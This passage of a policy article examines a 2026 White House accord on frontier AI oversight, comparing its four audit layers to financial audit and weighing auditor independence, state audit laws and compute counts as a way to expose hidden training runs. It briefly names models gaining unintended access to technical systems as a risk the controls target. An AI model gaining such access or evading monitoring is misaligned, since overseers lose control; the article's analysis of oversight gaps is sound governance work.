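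Under this proposal, the technical teams report their own scaling. Someone hiding a run would presumably not report it, and the proposal has no separate count of computing to reveal the omission. The closest thing is a suggestion that a national laboratory study whether energy monitoring can detect unauthorised runs, as a way to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty. The same measurements could work inside a single project, where the auditors would have access to every meter.

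### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The accord has four layers, each with a rough counterpart in financial oversight, though its purpose is different.

| Layer | Counterpart in finance | What the accord covers |
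|---|---|---|
| Controls inside the company | Internal control over financial reporting | What models can do, and whether they behave as intended |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit | Whether monitoring works and staff fix problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | External auditor | Whether the controls and monitoring work |
| An independent board committee | Audit committee | The reports from both sets of reviewers |

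The resemblance is only structural. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the controls concern models' capabilities and whether models do what their developers intend, known as alignment. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. None of this concerns spending or whether the company knows about every model on its chips.

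The first layer arguably covers hidden runs, because companies promise to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and an unmonitored model would breach that promise. But the outside auditor would most naturally test the monitoring on the models the company presents. To find a model the company left out, the auditor would have to ask for evidence that the list was complete, and the most obvious evidence is a count of the company's computing.

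A company is free to have its auditor check what its computing was used for. The accord sets no technical standard for what auditors must test, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so they could add a count of computing later. Antitrust risk might make them wary of doing this together. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and says that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

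#### What the companies have done since

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report based on a White House statement, mentions nothing about spending or records of computing. The controls it describes are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.

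Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies rent computing to frontier labs, so they could confirm how many hours a lab had received and when. A lab can ask for this confirmation without the accord, as financial auditors already do, but a standard that suppliers had agreed to would save each auditor from negotiating for the data.

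#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays for the work. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on them.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the accord has no equivalent of the audit committee's power to hire the auditor or of the PCAOB's inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including standard contracts that would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and other ways of paying for audits. The accord's board committee could at least hire the auditor, which would matter a great deal if managers were hiding a run.

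The other gap is expertise. Desai argues that assessments need both technical evaluators and people experienced in testing controls and evidence, because neither group can do everything. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has begun to combine the two kinds of work by pairing its SOC 2 examinations of companies' security controls with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A use audit would need a similar pairing, but with engineers who understand training clusters.

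### State audit laws

Some states have gone beyond voluntary commitments. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and Crowell & Moring describes it as part of a wave of state laws on safety plans and incident reports. The firm also reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a California bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them.

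A registry covers who may audit, but not what the auditor examines. It could make it harder for a lab to hire an unqualified friend, and it would give a lab engineer somewhere to complain if they thought an auditor had ignored a warning.

Illinois's requirement could do more against a hidden run, depending on how auditors apply it. To check whether a developer follows its safety plan, an auditor needs a list of the models the plan covers. If the auditor accepts the developer's own list, a secret model stays hidden and the audit can still end with a clean report. The auditor would do better to start from the chips in the racks and test whether the list is complete, as with an asset register.
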